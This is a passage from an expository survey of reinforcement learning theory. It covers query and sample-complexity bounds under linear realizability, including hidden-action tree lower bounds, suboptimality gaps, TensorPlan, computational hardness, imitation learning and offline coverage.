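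- An action that already occurs in the sequence also ends the game, without any reward.
- Any other action pays nothing and extends the sequence by one. At the last step, it instead pays a reward of 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise.

Only the identity of $a^*$ is hidden from the planner. A simulator also accepts queries at sequences that contain $a^*$, which no episode can reach. At these sequences, we can define every new action to end the game and give its required Q-value as the reward, and repeated actions to give zero reward.

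The Q-function is meant to be

$$Q^*_h(s,a) = \tfrac13\Big[c_h + \big(\tfrac23\big)^{h-1}\sigma_{sa}\,\langle u_a, u_{a^*}\rangle\Big],$$

where $c_h$ is a bias that depends only on the step, and $\sigma_{sa}$ is a scaling factor between 1/4 and 1. This is linear in the features

$$\phi_h(s,a) = \Big(c_h,\ \big(\tfrac23\big)^{h-1}\sigma_{sa}\,u_a\Big)$$

with the parameter $\theta^* = \frac13(1, u_{a^*})$, which is the same at every step. Repeated actions and game-over states have the feature vector zero. (Dividing all the features by 1.61 brings their lengths below 1.) The features must not depend on $a^*$, since the planner sees them. All the information about $a^*$ is in $\theta^*$.

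### Making the values satisfy the Bellman equation

It remains to choose $c_h$ and $\sigma_{sa}$ so that the formula gives the true optimal values. Suppose that at step $h$ the planner takes a new action $a$ other than $a^*$. The reward is 0, and the best continuation is to play $a^*$ in the new state $sa$, so the Bellman equation requires

$$Q^*_h(s,a) = Q^*_{h+1}(sa, a^*).$$

Insert the formula on both sides and note that $\langle u_{a^*},u_{a^*}\rangle = 1$. If the biases satisfy $c_h - c_{h+1} = \frac58(\frac23)^h$, the equation becomes

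$$\sigma_{(sa)a^*} = \tfrac58 + \tfrac32\,\sigma_{sa}\,\langle u_a, u_{a^*}\rangle.$$

The scaling factor of $a^*$ in the new state is thus fixed by quantities from the previous step. But a rule that applied only to $a^*$ would give it away. The construction therefore uses the same rule for every action $b$:

$$\sigma_{(sa)b} = \tfrac58 + \tfrac32\,\sigma_{sa}\,\langle u_a, u_b\rangle,$$

starting with a factor of 1 for every action in the start state. For $b = a^*$ this is what the Bellman equation demands, and for other actions it does no harm.

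The factors stay in their range because the inner products are small. If $\sigma_{sa}$ is between 1/4 and 1, the last term is between −3/8 and 3/8, so the new factor is between 5/8 − 3/8 = 1/4 and 5/8 + 3/8 = 1. If $b$ were equal to $a$, the inner product would be 1 and each repetition would multiply the factor by at least 1.5, which is why repeating an action ends the game.

The range also ensures that $a^*$ is optimal everywhere. In the formula for $Q^*$, the action $a^*$ contributes a factor of at least 1/4 times an inner product of 1, while any other new action contributes at most 1 times 1/4, and repeated actions have value 0.

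Suppose the horizon is long and two wrong actions, $a$ and $b$, satisfy $\langle u_a,u_{a^*}\rangle = 0.2$, $\langle u_b,u_{a^*}\rangle = 0.1$ and $\langle u_a,u_b\rangle = -0.1$. The biases of the first three steps are then about 1.25, 0.833 and 0.556.

| Step | State | Action | Scaling factor | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | $a^*$ | 1 | 0.750 |
| 1 | start | $a$ | 1 | 0.483 |
| 2 | $(a)$ | $a^*$ | 0.925 | 0.483 |
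| 2 | $(a)$ | $b$ | 0.475 | 0.288 |
| 3 | $(a,b)$ | $a^*$ | 0.696 | 0.288 |

Playing $a$ first loses 0.267, and the value of the next state under $a^*$ equals the value of having chosen $a$, as it should. The same is true for $b$ one step later.

At the last step there is no next state, so the Q-value has to equal the expected reward. With $c_H = \frac12(\frac23)^H$, the chance that a wrong action pays 1 is

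$$\tfrac13\big(\tfrac23\big)^H\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac32\,\sigma_{sa}\langle u_a,u_{a^*}\rangle\Big),$$

which is always between $\frac1{24}$ and $\frac7{24}$ of $(\frac23)^H$. The bias term keeps it positive. Without the bias, about half of the wrong actions would need negative rewards.

### Why the values have to shrink

A simpler construction without the factor of 2/3 per step fails. Suppose we drop the bias and the scaling, and set the Q-value of every action $a$ to $\langle u_a,u_{a^*}\rangle$. Then every state has value 1, because $a^*$ is always available. For the Bellman equation to hold, a wrong action must have a reward of $\langle u_a,u_{a^*}\rangle - 1$, which is between −1.25 and −0.75. As RL Theory explains, these rewards are large enough to detect through the noise. Each one also measures the inner product of a known vector with the unknown $u_{a^*}$, so the planner could regress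 the rewards on the features and find $a^*$.

Because the values shrink, the rewards in the middle of the tree can be zero for every wrong action. Information about the inner products then appears at the last step, where the signal is exponentially weak.

If the vectors' inner products are at most $\tau$, the same calculation allows the values to shrink by a factor of $2\tau/(1-\tau)$ per step. This factor is 2/3 for $\tau = 1/4$. For $\tau = 1/5$ it is 1/2, which is enough for the $2^H$ in the theorem. A smaller $\tau$ weakens the last-step signal further but allows fewer actions, since $k$ can be at most about $e^{d\tau^2/8}$.

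This particular construction needs many actions, because with only two the planner could try both in the start state and see which one gives a reward of 0.75.

### What a planner sees

To show that no planner can find $a^*$ cheaply, compare each MDP with a neutral one. The neutral MDP has the same tree and the same features, but no action is special and all rewards are 0. While it queries an MDP with a hidden $a^*$, the planner gets exactly the answers the neutral MDP would give until one of two things happens:

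1. A query names $a^*$, either as the action or within the sequence that describes the state.
2. A last-step query returns a reward of 1.

The neutral MDP has no $a^*$, so the planner's behaviour there cannot depend on it. Each query includes at most $H$ actions, so $n$ queries include at most $nH$ of the $k$ candidates. If $a^*$ is a uniformly random candidate, the chance that $n$ queries include it is at most $nH/k$. The chance that some last-step query returns reward 1 is at most $n$ times the largest probability of that reward at the last step. If both chances are small, the planner probably learns nothing about $a^*$ except that it is not among the actions already tried.

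A sound planner needs that information at its first call. In the start state, every other action is worth at least 1/4 less than $a^*$, so a planner that returns $a^*$ with probability $p$ loses at least $(1-p)/4$. RL Theory uses $\delta = 9/128$, or about 0.07, which requires $p$ to be at least 0.72.

### A numerical case

Take $d = 3{,}201$ features, one for the bias and 3,200 for the action vectors, and $H = 50$ steps. With $\tau = 1/4$, the lemma allows

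$$k = e^{3200/128} = e^{25} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{10}$$

actions. The random draw behind the lemma works out with little to spare. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ pairs of vectors, and each violates the limit of 1/4 with probability at most $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the expected number of violations is at most 1/2.

With $H = 50$, $(\frac23)^{H}$ is $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$, and the chance of a last-step reward is at most about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per query. Suppose a planner makes 100 million queries. These involve at most 5 billion actions, so they include a random $a^*$ with probability at most 7%, and they produce a last-step reward with probability at most 5%. In at least 88% of cases, then, the planner has seen only zeros and must guess among the tens of billions of remaining actions, but it needs to be right 72% of the time.

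The theorem counts expected queries, and a planner might sometimes use many more than its average. If the average is $N$, cutting the planner off after $n$ queries affects at most a fraction $N/n$ of its runs. Hence

$$\frac Nn \;\ge\; 0.72 - 1.15\times 10^{-9}\, n,$$

where the last term adds up the two probabilities above. At $n = 3.1 \times 10^8$ this gives $N \ge 1.1 \times 10^8$. Every sound planner thus needs at least about 100 million expected queries on one of these MDPs.

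The effect of the sequential structure can be measured by removing it. If the planner could draw rewards of 0 or 1 with mean $Q^*$ in the start state, regression with well-chosen actions would identify $a^*$ with 95% probability after about 3 million draws. The gap between this and the lower bound is modest at this size but grows quickly. Doubling the vector dimension to 6,400 and the horizon to 100 raises the lower bound to about $2 \times 10^{17}$, while regression would need about 11 million draws.

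The counting also favors the planner by assuming that a single last-step reward of 1 reveals $a^*$. Every wrong action yields that reward with a probability of the same order, so one success is weak evidence of which action is best. But this family of MDPs cannot be much harder than the bound suggests, since a planner can try each of the $7.2 \times 10^{10}$ actions once in the start state.

### Discounted problems

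The version published in 2021 also covers discounted problems, where the bound is $e^{\Omega(d)}$ with no horizon term because the depth of the tree is no longer a parameter of the problem. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the Bellman equation for a wrong action becomes $Q^*_h(s,a) = \gamma\,Q^*_{h+1}(sa,a^*)$, and multiplying the features at step $h$ by $\gamma^{-(h-1)}$ makes it hold again. If $\gamma$ is above 2/3, the values still shrink, since each step multiplies them by $2/(3\gamma)$, or 0.673 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The designer can therefore make the tree deep enough for the signal at the bottom to be as faint as desired, so only the search among the actions limits the planner. The values stay exactly linear because $\theta^*$ is the same at every step and the tree ends in game-over states.

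### An algorithm that uses exponentially many queries

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári also give an upper bound. Least-squares value iteration, the control version of the backward regressions in LSPE, finds a policy within $\delta$ of the best with about

$$\frac{H^5\,(2d)^{H+1}}{\delta^2}$$

queries, up to logarithmic factors. The number of states and actions does not appear.

At each step, the algorithm uses optimal experimental design to choose which state-action pairs to query, so that the queries cover the feature directions as well as possible. Its regression targets use the largest estimated Q-value in the next state, whereas LSPE uses the estimate for the target policy's action.

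As in LSPE with the best possible coverage, each regression can multiply an inherited error by up to $\sqrt d$, so an error can grow by a factor of $d^{H/2}$ over $H$ steps. To compensate, the noise at the last step must be smaller by the same factor. This takes $d^H$ times as many samples, because the sample size scales with the inverse square of the noise. The $d$ unknowns in each regression contribute the remaining factor of $d$. The planner can offset the error amplification with more queries because it chooses its own data.

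For a fixed horizon, this bound is polynomial in $d$. At $H = 2$, for instance, it grows like $d^3$. The exponential lower bound therefore needs both $d$ and $H$ to be large, as the minimum in the theorem indicates. Between the two bounds there is a wide gap:

| Regime | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ fixed, $d$ growing | constant in $d$ | about $d^{H+1}$ |
| $d$ fixed, $H$ growing | constant in $H$ | about $(2d)^{H+1}$ |
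| both growing in proportion | exponential in $H$ | $H^{H}$, up to factors exponential in $H$ |

In the middle row, with five features, the theorem does not rule out a planner whose number of queries grows slowly with the horizon, while the upper bound grows tenfold with every step. In the numerical case above, the lower bound is about $10^{8}$ and the upper bound about $10^{205}$, but those MDPs can be solved with $7 \times 10^{10}$ queries because of their special structure. Other methods do better under additional assumptions. The algorithms for linear $Q^*$ that *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) reviews all add some condition, such as requiring both a simulator and a minimum gap between the best action and the others.

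### What this means for offline data

The theorem is about a planner that collects its own data, unlike the offline result of Wang, Foster and Kakade, but it also implies a lower bound for offline methods. Suppose an offline method could find a near-optimal policy from $n$ records drawn from a fixed distribution. A planner could draw state-action pairs from the same distribution, query the simulator at each and run the offline method on the results. This planner would be sound and use $n$ queries, so the lower bound applies to $n$ too.

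The argument requires only that the planner can carry out the sampling without knowing $a^*$. Zanette calls a set of queries policy-free if it does not depend on which MDP in the class is the real one. The lower bound covers every such set. It also covers episodes recorded by any policy fixed in advance, since the planner can replay an episode with at most $H$ queries. If a policy picks actions uniformly at random in the numerical case, an episode includes $a^*$ with probability less than one in a billion.

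With a fixed horizon and linear $Q^*$, finding a good policy can take exponentially many records even when the data come from uniformly random actions, which cover the features well. In the start state, the feature vectors of these actions are spread almost evenly over all directions, so the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is close to the largest possible. The same holds up to a constant factor at later steps, once we rescale each step's features.

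This result assumes less about the function class than the coin-flip instance does, because only $Q^*$ has to be linear. In exchange, it covers a whole range of data distributions. Better data would solve the small coin-flip instance, but for these very large MDPs, polynomially many records are not enough, whatever distribution is chosen in advance.

The result covers only finite data. Zanette observes that these MDPs become easy if the learner receives exact expected rewards. All steps share $\theta^*$, so the exact last-step rewards of $d$ actions with linearly independent feature vectors determine it, however small those rewards are. Zanette's own discounted instances are hard even with exact feedback, but they become easy if the learner can adapt its queries to earlier feedback.

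The problem becomes easy if some of the data come from the optimal policy. An episode of that policy consists of playing $a^*$, receiving a reward of 0.75 and ending the game. No other first action is ever rewarded, so a single optimal episode identifies $a^*$. If one episode in a thousand came from the optimal policy, 3,000 episodes would include at least one such episode with probability 95%. The lower bound does not apply to such data, because their distribution depends on $a^*$ and a planner could not imitate it.

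By contrast, no data distribution gives a small concentrability constant $C$ in these MDPs, just as none does in a large binary tree. A policy can start with any of the $7.2 \times 10^{10}$ actions, so $C$ is at least $7.2 \times 10^{10}$. These MDPs therefore leave open whether realizability is enough when $C$ is small.

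## Which extra structure helps a learner that can interact?

The hidden-action tree of Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári has an enormous number of actions, and at late steps the best one is barely better than the others. Only the optimal policy's Q-function is linear, and the last-step rewards are random. Each of these properties suggests an assumption that would exclude the tree. Some of these assumptions restore efficient learning, one of them only if the learner has a simulator.

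### A gap between the best action and the rest

The suboptimality gap of action $a$ in state $s$ is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the largest $Q^*$-value in $s$. Suppose every suboptimal action in every state has a gap of at least $\Delta$.

With a simulator, this assumption and a linear $Q^*$ are enough. The algorithm of Du and colleagues works backwards from the last step. At each step it picks $d$ state-action pairs such that every feature vector is a combination of theirs with coefficients between −1 and 1. It starts many episodes from each pair, follows the policy already found for later steps, and averages the total rewards. If each average is within $\Delta/(2d)$ of the truth, every prediction at that step is within $\Delta/2$, and the action with the highest prediction is exactly optimal in every state.

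Errors don't multiply across steps because the policy for the later steps is exactly optimal, so the total rewards collected starting one step earlier are again unbiased samples of $Q^*$. With 10 features, 20 steps, total rewards between 0 and 1 and $\Delta = 0.1$, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 36 million partial episodes are enough for a 95% chance of success. The required number grows like $d^3H/\Delta^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

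The suboptimality gap does not help a learner that can only play episodes from the start. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that such a learner may need $2^{\Omega(\min\{d,H\})}$ samples even when the gap is at least 1/24 everywhere.

Their construction again gives each action $a$ a vector $v_a$ of length 1, with inner products between −1/6 and 1/6, and hides one special action $a^*$. A state records only the last action taken, and there is one extra state, "over", which an episode never leaves. Write $p(a,b) = \frac13 + \langle v_a, v_b\rangle$, which is between 1/6 and 1/2. An episode starts in a random state, and before the last step, a state $a$ other than $a^*$ works like this:

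| Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $a^*$ | $p(a,a^*)$ | over |
| $a$ again | 1/8 | over |
| any other $b$ | $-\frac13\,p(a,b)$ | $b$ with probability $p(a,b)$, otherwise over |

After moving to state $b$, the best continuation is to play $a^*$, which is worth $\frac13 + \langle v_b, v_{a^*}\rangle$. The value of playing $b$ is therefore

$$-\tfrac13\,p(a,b) + p(a,b)\big(\tfrac13 + \langle v_b, v_{a^*}\rangle\big) = p(a,b)\,\langle v_b, v_{a^*}\rangle,$$

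which is linear in the known feature vector $p(a,b)\,v_b$. (One additional coordinate takes care of repeated actions and the "over" state.) Playing $a^*$ is worth at least 1/6, repeating an action 1/8, and anything else at most 1/12, so the gap is at least 1/24.

Before the last step, nothing the learner observes depends on $a^*$ unless it plays $a^*$. The last-step rewards equal the $Q^*$-values and do reveal $a^*$, but an episode continues after each move with probability at most 1/2. For example, 7,201 features allow $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, actions. With a horizon of 50, an episode reaches the last step with probability at most $2^{-49}$, and on average it tries at most two actions before it ends. After a billion episodes, the learner has less than a 3% chance of having found $a^*$ and has almost certainly never seen a last-step reward.

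A learner with a simulator can query the last step directly. Each reward there measures the inner product of a known vector with $v_{a^*}$, so 7,200 well-chosen queries determine the hidden action. An online learner almost never reaches these rewards, although they are large. In the earlier tree, the informative rewards are easy to query but too small to detect.

Assuming that every state is reachable does not help. Wang, Wang and Kakade modify the example so that $a^*$ leads to a special state from which the learner can reach every other state. But the learner must first find $a^*$ to reach the special state.

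They also give two conditions under which the gap is enough for an online learner, with a sample complexity that does not depend on the number of actions. The first requires the loss $V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)$, over the states a policy visits at a given step, to have a mean square at most a constant times the square of its mean. This excludes losses that are large but very rare. In the hard example, a policy can lose a constant amount only in the fraction $2^{-(h-1)}$ of episodes that survive to step $h$, so the ratio of the mean square to the squared mean is at least $2^{h-1}$. The second requires features with no heavy tails in any direction, such as Gaussian features.

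### Few actions

Both hard examples have a number of actions exponential in $d$. In the paper on TensorPlan and few actions, Weisz, Szepesvári and György showed in 2021 that far fewer are enough for hardness. Once the number of actions $A$ is at least $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$, a planner with a simulator needs

$$2^{\Omega(\min(d^{1/4},\,H^{1/2}))}$$

queries, even if transitions are deterministic. With $10^8$ features and 10,000 steps, the threshold is 100 actions. The exponent is also much smaller than in the earlier bound, so the result only becomes severe for very large problems.

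The secret is now a corner $w^*$ of a cube with $p$ dimensions, where $p$ is about $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$. The planner picks one corner after another by changing coordinates, and each pick must differ from the previous one in at least a quarter of the coordinates. A pick with fewer than $p/4$ wrong coordinates wins the largest reward still available. Each miss multiplies that reward by

$$g(x) = 1 - \frac{x}{p} + \frac{x(x-1)}{2p^2},$$

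where $x$ is the number of coordinates the planner changed. For $p = 100$, the factor is 0.78 or less, so after 100 misses the chance of a final reward is below $2 \times 10^{-11}$. A pick is close enough to only about one corner in eleven million. The planner must search blindly or wait for a reward that almost never comes.

The function $g$ consists of the first terms in the expansion of $(1-1/p)^x$. The exact power would shrink the reward just as well, but it is not a low-degree polynomial. With $g$, the optimal value is a degree-4 polynomial in the $p$ coordinates of $w^*$. Such a polynomial has about $p^4$ coefficients, so about $p^4$ features make it linear, which gives the $d^{1/4}$ in the theorem.

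If the number of actions stays fixed while $d$ and $H$ grow, polynomially many queries can be enough. The algorithm, TensorPlan, comes from Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*. It assumes that the optimal state values are linear, $V^*_h(s) = \phi_h(s)^\top\theta^*$, and needs to query only states it has already encountered. The true parameter satisfies a consistency condition. In every state $s$, there is some action $a$ for which

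$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{h+1}(s')\big]^\top\theta - \phi_h(s)^\top\theta = 0.$$

The condition is nonlinear in $\theta$ because it only has to hold for some action. But at least one of $A$ numbers is zero exactly when their product is zero. The expanded product is linear in the $A$-fold products of entries of the vector $(1,\theta)$, of which there are $(d+1)^A$.

TensorPlan keeps a set of candidate parameters and always tests the one with the highest predicted value at the start state. It plays episodes, choosing in each state the action that comes closest to satisfying the condition. If no action comes close enough, it adds the corresponding equation to its list and picks a new candidate. Without noise, each failure rules out a new direction, so at most $(d+1)^A$ failures can occur. If the candidate passes in enough episodes, the expected rewards along the way add up to its predicted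 value. The policy is then near-optimal, because the true parameter is still in the set and no parameter in the set has a higher predicted value.

With 10 features, the limit on failures is 121 for 2 actions, 161,051 for 5 actions and 26 billion for 10. The full guarantee is polynomial in $(dH/\delta)^A$ and in the length of $\theta^*$, where $\delta$ is the permitted loss. Even for two actions, the bound grows like $d^4H^{12}/\delta^6$. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by 4,096, so the result is a theoretical separation rather than a practical algorithm.

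Weisz, Szepesvári and György extended the guarantee to linear $Q^*$, but only for deterministic transitions. They left open the case of random transitions and a fixed number of actions.

Replacing one choice among 1,000 actions with ten yes-or-no choices does not, in general, avoid the problem of many actions. The horizon becomes only ten times as long, but the intermediate states also need features that keep the values linear. If there were a general way to construct such features in low dimension, TensorPlan could solve the cube example with polynomially many queries, which the lower bound rules out.

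Weisz, Amortila and colleagues also give a simpler hard example for episodes without a time limit. A planner moves on the grid $\{-1,0,1\}^d$, changing one coordinate at a time. Every step costs 1, except that staying at a secret corner $s^*$ is free. The cost of the best route from $s$ is the distance to the corner, $d - \langle s, s^*\rangle$, which is linear in $s$. There are about $2d$ actions, but with $d = 40$ there are about a trillion corners to check. With a time limit, the cost would no longer be linear, because from a distant state it would be the number of steps left, wherever the corner is.

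### Every policy's values are linear

All-policy realizability helps more than any restriction on the number of actions. With a simulator, it makes least-squares policy iteration efficient, and Du and colleagues obtain the same kind of guarantee with the backward algorithm they use for the gap case. Here the policy for the later steps is only approximately optimal, but each step adds a loss of at most $\varepsilon/H$, so the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz also treat values that are only approximately linear in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019).

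Without a simulator, the question stayed open until Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs Is as Easy as in Linear MDPs*, gave an algorithm that needs polynomially many online episodes. They start from *linear MDPs*, a class that researchers already knew how to learn online. In a linear MDP, the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features, which implies that every policy's Q-function is linear. The converse is false, as a small example shows:

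| State | Action | Feature | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | left | 1 | 0 | U |
| start | right | 1 | 1 | W |
| start | stop | 0 | 0 | end |
| U | either | 1 | 1 | end |
| W | either | 0 | 0 | end |

Left and right both have value 1 under every policy, and all the Q-functions are linear with parameter 1. But the MDP is not linear, because left and right have the same feature and different rewards. If we skip U and W, where the choice of action makes no difference, and add their rewards to the step before, left and right both have reward 1 and the MDP becomes linear.

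Weisz, György and Szepesvári prove that such states are the only obstacle. They define the range of a state as the most that the choice of action there can change the value of any policy. If every state has a range of at least $\alpha$, the MDP is linear, with parameters whose length grows like $1/\alpha$.

If two policies differ only at a next state $s'$, and one has value $\alpha$ higher there, then their Q-functions one step earlier differ by $\alpha\,P(s'|s,a)$. Both Q-functions are linear in the features, so their difference is too, and dividing by $\alpha$ shows that $P(s'|s,a)$ is also linear in the features.

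In states with a small range, the choice of action matters little. A learner that was given these states could take a fixed action in them and run an algorithm for linear MDPs on the rest. The algorithm SkippyEleanor is not given them, so it has to guess. For each step, it keeps an ellipsoid that contains the parameters of all policies and uses it to estimate the ranges. When the data are inconsistent with a guess, it shrinks the ellipsoid and tries again. This can happen only a limited number of times, which keeps the number of episodes polynomial.

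This assumption therefore separates interactive from offline learning. The coin-flip instance satisfies it but still requires exponentially many offline records. The separation concerns only the number of samples. SkippyEleanor is not computationally efficient, and in 2023 it was open whether any efficient online algorithm exists, though efficient algorithms were already known for learners with a simulator.

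### Deterministic dynamics and rewards

If transitions and rewards are deterministic, a linear $Q^*$ is enough for efficient learning, even online and with any number of actions. Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, proposed an algorithm that plays suboptimally in at most $dH$ episodes. With 10 features and 20 steps, it plays optimally in all but at most 200 episodes.

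The optimistic constraint propagation algorithm keeps every Q-function in the class that is consistent with its observations. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of these functions. After the episode, it constrains the value of the action taken at each step to lie between the lowest and highest values still possible, given the reward and the next state.

Each suboptimal episode gives the learner the exact value of a new feature direction. A direction is known if the constraints fix its value exactly, and the learner plays optimally in any episode with only known directions. In any other episode, the learner plays optimally after the last step at which it takes an action with an unknown direction, because all later directions are known. The value of the next state is then exact, and adding the reward gives the exact value of the unknown direction. Each step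 has at most $d$ independent directions, so this can happen at most $dH$ times.

For a general class of functions, the bound on the number of suboptimal episodes is the class's *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which the values at earlier pairs never determine the value at the next. A bound linear in this dimension is the best possible, because Wen and Van Roy construct problems in which any algorithm plays suboptimally in at least that many episodes.

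The argument needs both exact observations and exact linearity. It doesn't apply to the hidden-action tree, whose last-step rewards are noisy, or to the binary tree of Du and colleagues, whose values are only approximately linear.

Wang, Wang and Kakade recall from earlier work that a learner can handle noisy rewards if transitions are deterministic and there is also a gap. A plausible reason is that the learner can return to any state it has visited by repeating the same actions. It can then average out the noise there, much as it could with a simulator, and the gap lets it choose exactly optimal actions from good estimates.

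### Few samples can still mean a lot of computation

These guarantees cover only the number of samples, and the computation can still be intractable. The clearest case is when both $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are linear. Polynomially many samples are enough for any number of actions if linearity holds in all states and the learner knows all the features in advance. But Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem unless NP = RP, even with two actions and deterministic transitions. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

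The proof turns a logical formula into an MDP. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_5$", and it has at most one assignment of true and false that satisfies them all. Each state is an assignment. The learner sees a clause that the assignment violates and chooses which of its three variables to flip. At least one of the three must differ from the solution, so one of the actions always moves closer to it. Reaching the solution gives a large reward, and running out of time gives a reward so rarely that a fast algorithm never sees one. A good policy therefore has to find the solution. (To get from three actions to two, the proof splits each choice into two smaller ones, which here increases the number of features only quadratically.)

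A learner with unlimited computing time needs few queries in this MDP. It repeatedly finds an assignment that satisfies all the clauses it has seen and queries the corresponding state. Each query reveals either the solution or a new clause, so the learner needs at most about as many queries as there are clauses. Finding each assignment takes no samples, but nobody knows how to do it quickly.

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which states that even randomised algorithms need exponential time to decide whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution. Under this hypothesis, the running time with three actions must be exponential in roughly $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4})$. The paper's best algorithm takes time exponential in about $\min(d, \sqrt H)$.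 The hardness again depends on noisy rewards, since with deterministic rewards an algorithm can solve the same problem in time of order $dH$.

### Learning from an expert

Interaction can also mean asking an expert for advice, as in imitation learning, where a learner tries to match the expert's performance without seeing any rewards. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the learner's class contains the expert's own Q-function, $Q^{\pi_E}$. It compares an offline learner, which receives recorded expert episodes, with an interactive learner, which plays its own episodes and can ask what the expert would do in the states it visits.

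For the interactive learner, realizability is enough. The difference in value between the expert and a policy $\pi$ is

$$\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\,Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,\pi)\Big],$$

where $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ would choose in $s$. The states in this sum are those that the *learner* visits, so the expert's answers there are exactly the data it needs. The true $Q^{\pi_E}$ is unknown, but the learner can choose a policy that does nearly as well as the expert according to every function in its class.

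Their algorithm, OVI, does this one step at a time, starting from the first. Once it has fixed the policy for steps 1 to $h-1$, the distribution of states at step $h$ no longer changes. The number of expert queries is of order

$$\frac{H^5\,Q_{\max}^4\,\log A\,\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal Q|$ is the number of functions in the class and $Q_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward. The number of actions enters only through its logarithm, because the learner does not have to discover good actions by trial and error. The dependence on accuracy is steep, since halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 16.

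Viano and colleagues prove that the same assumption is not enough for the offline learner. The number of episodes it needs must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the class of possible expert policies. A learner that aims only to match the expert's values may choose different actions of equal value, which can lead to states that the recorded episodes never visit.

In experiments on simulated control tasks, the learner had a smaller neural network than the expert, which makes it harder to copy the expert's actions exactly. OVI outperformed two methods that copy actions, one offline and one interactive, and an offline method based on values. Its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

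## Is it enough that the data cover every state a policy can reach?

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot play episodes or ask an expert, so any help has to come from the function class or the data. In the coin-flip instance of Wang and colleagues, the two-state example of Amortila and colleagues, and Zanette's MDPs, the data lack the decisive states, so concentrability fails. Does realizability suffice if the data satisfy concentrability with a moderate constant $C$?

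### Deterministic transitions

Coverage is enough if the transitions are deterministic. Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues point to Bellman error minimisation, a method that Chen and Jiang analyse. The Bellman error of a candidate function $f$ is the difference between $f(s,a)$ and its Bellman update $(\mathcal Tf)(s,a)$, and only $Q^*$ has no error anywhere. A learner could therefore look for the candidate with the smallest mean squared Bellman error over the data. This is sensible under concentrability, because if the mean squared error over the data is $x$, it is at most $Cx$ over the states and actions that any policy visits.

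The learner cannot compute $\mathcal Tf$, which is an average over all possible next states. It can only compare $f(s,a)$ with the recorded reward plus the best value of $f$ in the recorded next state. The mean squared difference is

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(s,a) - r - \max_{a'} f(s',a'))^2\big] = \mathbb E\big[(f-\mathcal Tf)^2\big] + \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(r+\max_{a'} f(s',a')\mid s,a)\big].$$

With deterministic transitions, the last term contains only reward noise, which is the same for every candidate, so minimising the left-hand side still finds $Q^*$. With random transitions, the last term depends on $f$, and minimising the left-hand side is biased towards functions that give similar values to different next states.

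For example, suppose that state A leads to U or W with equal probability, and the episode ends after either one. The reward is 1 in W and 0 in A and U. Half of the records start in A, a quarter in U, and a quarter in W.

| Candidate | A | U | W | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |

The wrong function looks twice as good as the correct one, and collecting more records doesn't change that. A simulator could remove the bias by drawing two independent next states from A, but a recorded transition contains only one next state.

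The coin-flip instance and the two-state example have deterministic transitions, so Bellman error minimisation solves them once the data satisfy concentrability. No change to their data could therefore turn them into counterexamples, which need random transitions.

### The conjecture

Chen and Jiang's 2019 conjecture concerns a learner that is given a class $\mathcal F$ consisting of the $Q^*$-functions of all the MDPs in some family, so realizability holds. The learner sees each state only through its *value profile*, the list of values that the functions in $\mathcal F$ give to the actions there. The conjecture is that for some family, no such learner can succeed with a number of records polynomial in $C$, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $\ln|\mathcal F|$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

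Without masking, the conjecture cannot be proved with a family of exponential size, the kind often used in statistical lower-bound proofs. A learner that knows a family $\mathcal M$ of candidate MDPs can compute the Bellman update of every member's $Q^*$ in every other member. This gives it a second function class that contains all the updates it needs, and Chen and Jiang show that a constant times $C\ln|\mathcal M|/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ records are then enough. Because this bound grows with the logarithm of $|\mathcal M|$, it is only polynomial when $|\mathcal M|$ is exponential.

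Small tabular MDPs cannot give an exponential lower bound either. If the data cover all state-action pairs evenly, a learner can merge the states that share a value profile and plan in the smaller MDP. By realizability, merged states have the same $Q^*$-values, and the number of records the learner needs is polynomial in the size of the table.

In November 2021, Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture in a stronger form, without masking. For every $S\ge 9$ and every discount factor between 1/2 and 1, they construct a family of MDPs with at most $S$ states and two actions, a class of only two functions, and a data distribution with the following properties:

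- The class contains the Q-function of every policy in every MDP of the family, and $C$ is at most 16.
- Every algorithm with fewer than $c\,S^{1/3}$ records loses at least $c'/(1-\gamma)$ on some MDP in the family, where $c$ and $c'$ are fixed positive constants.

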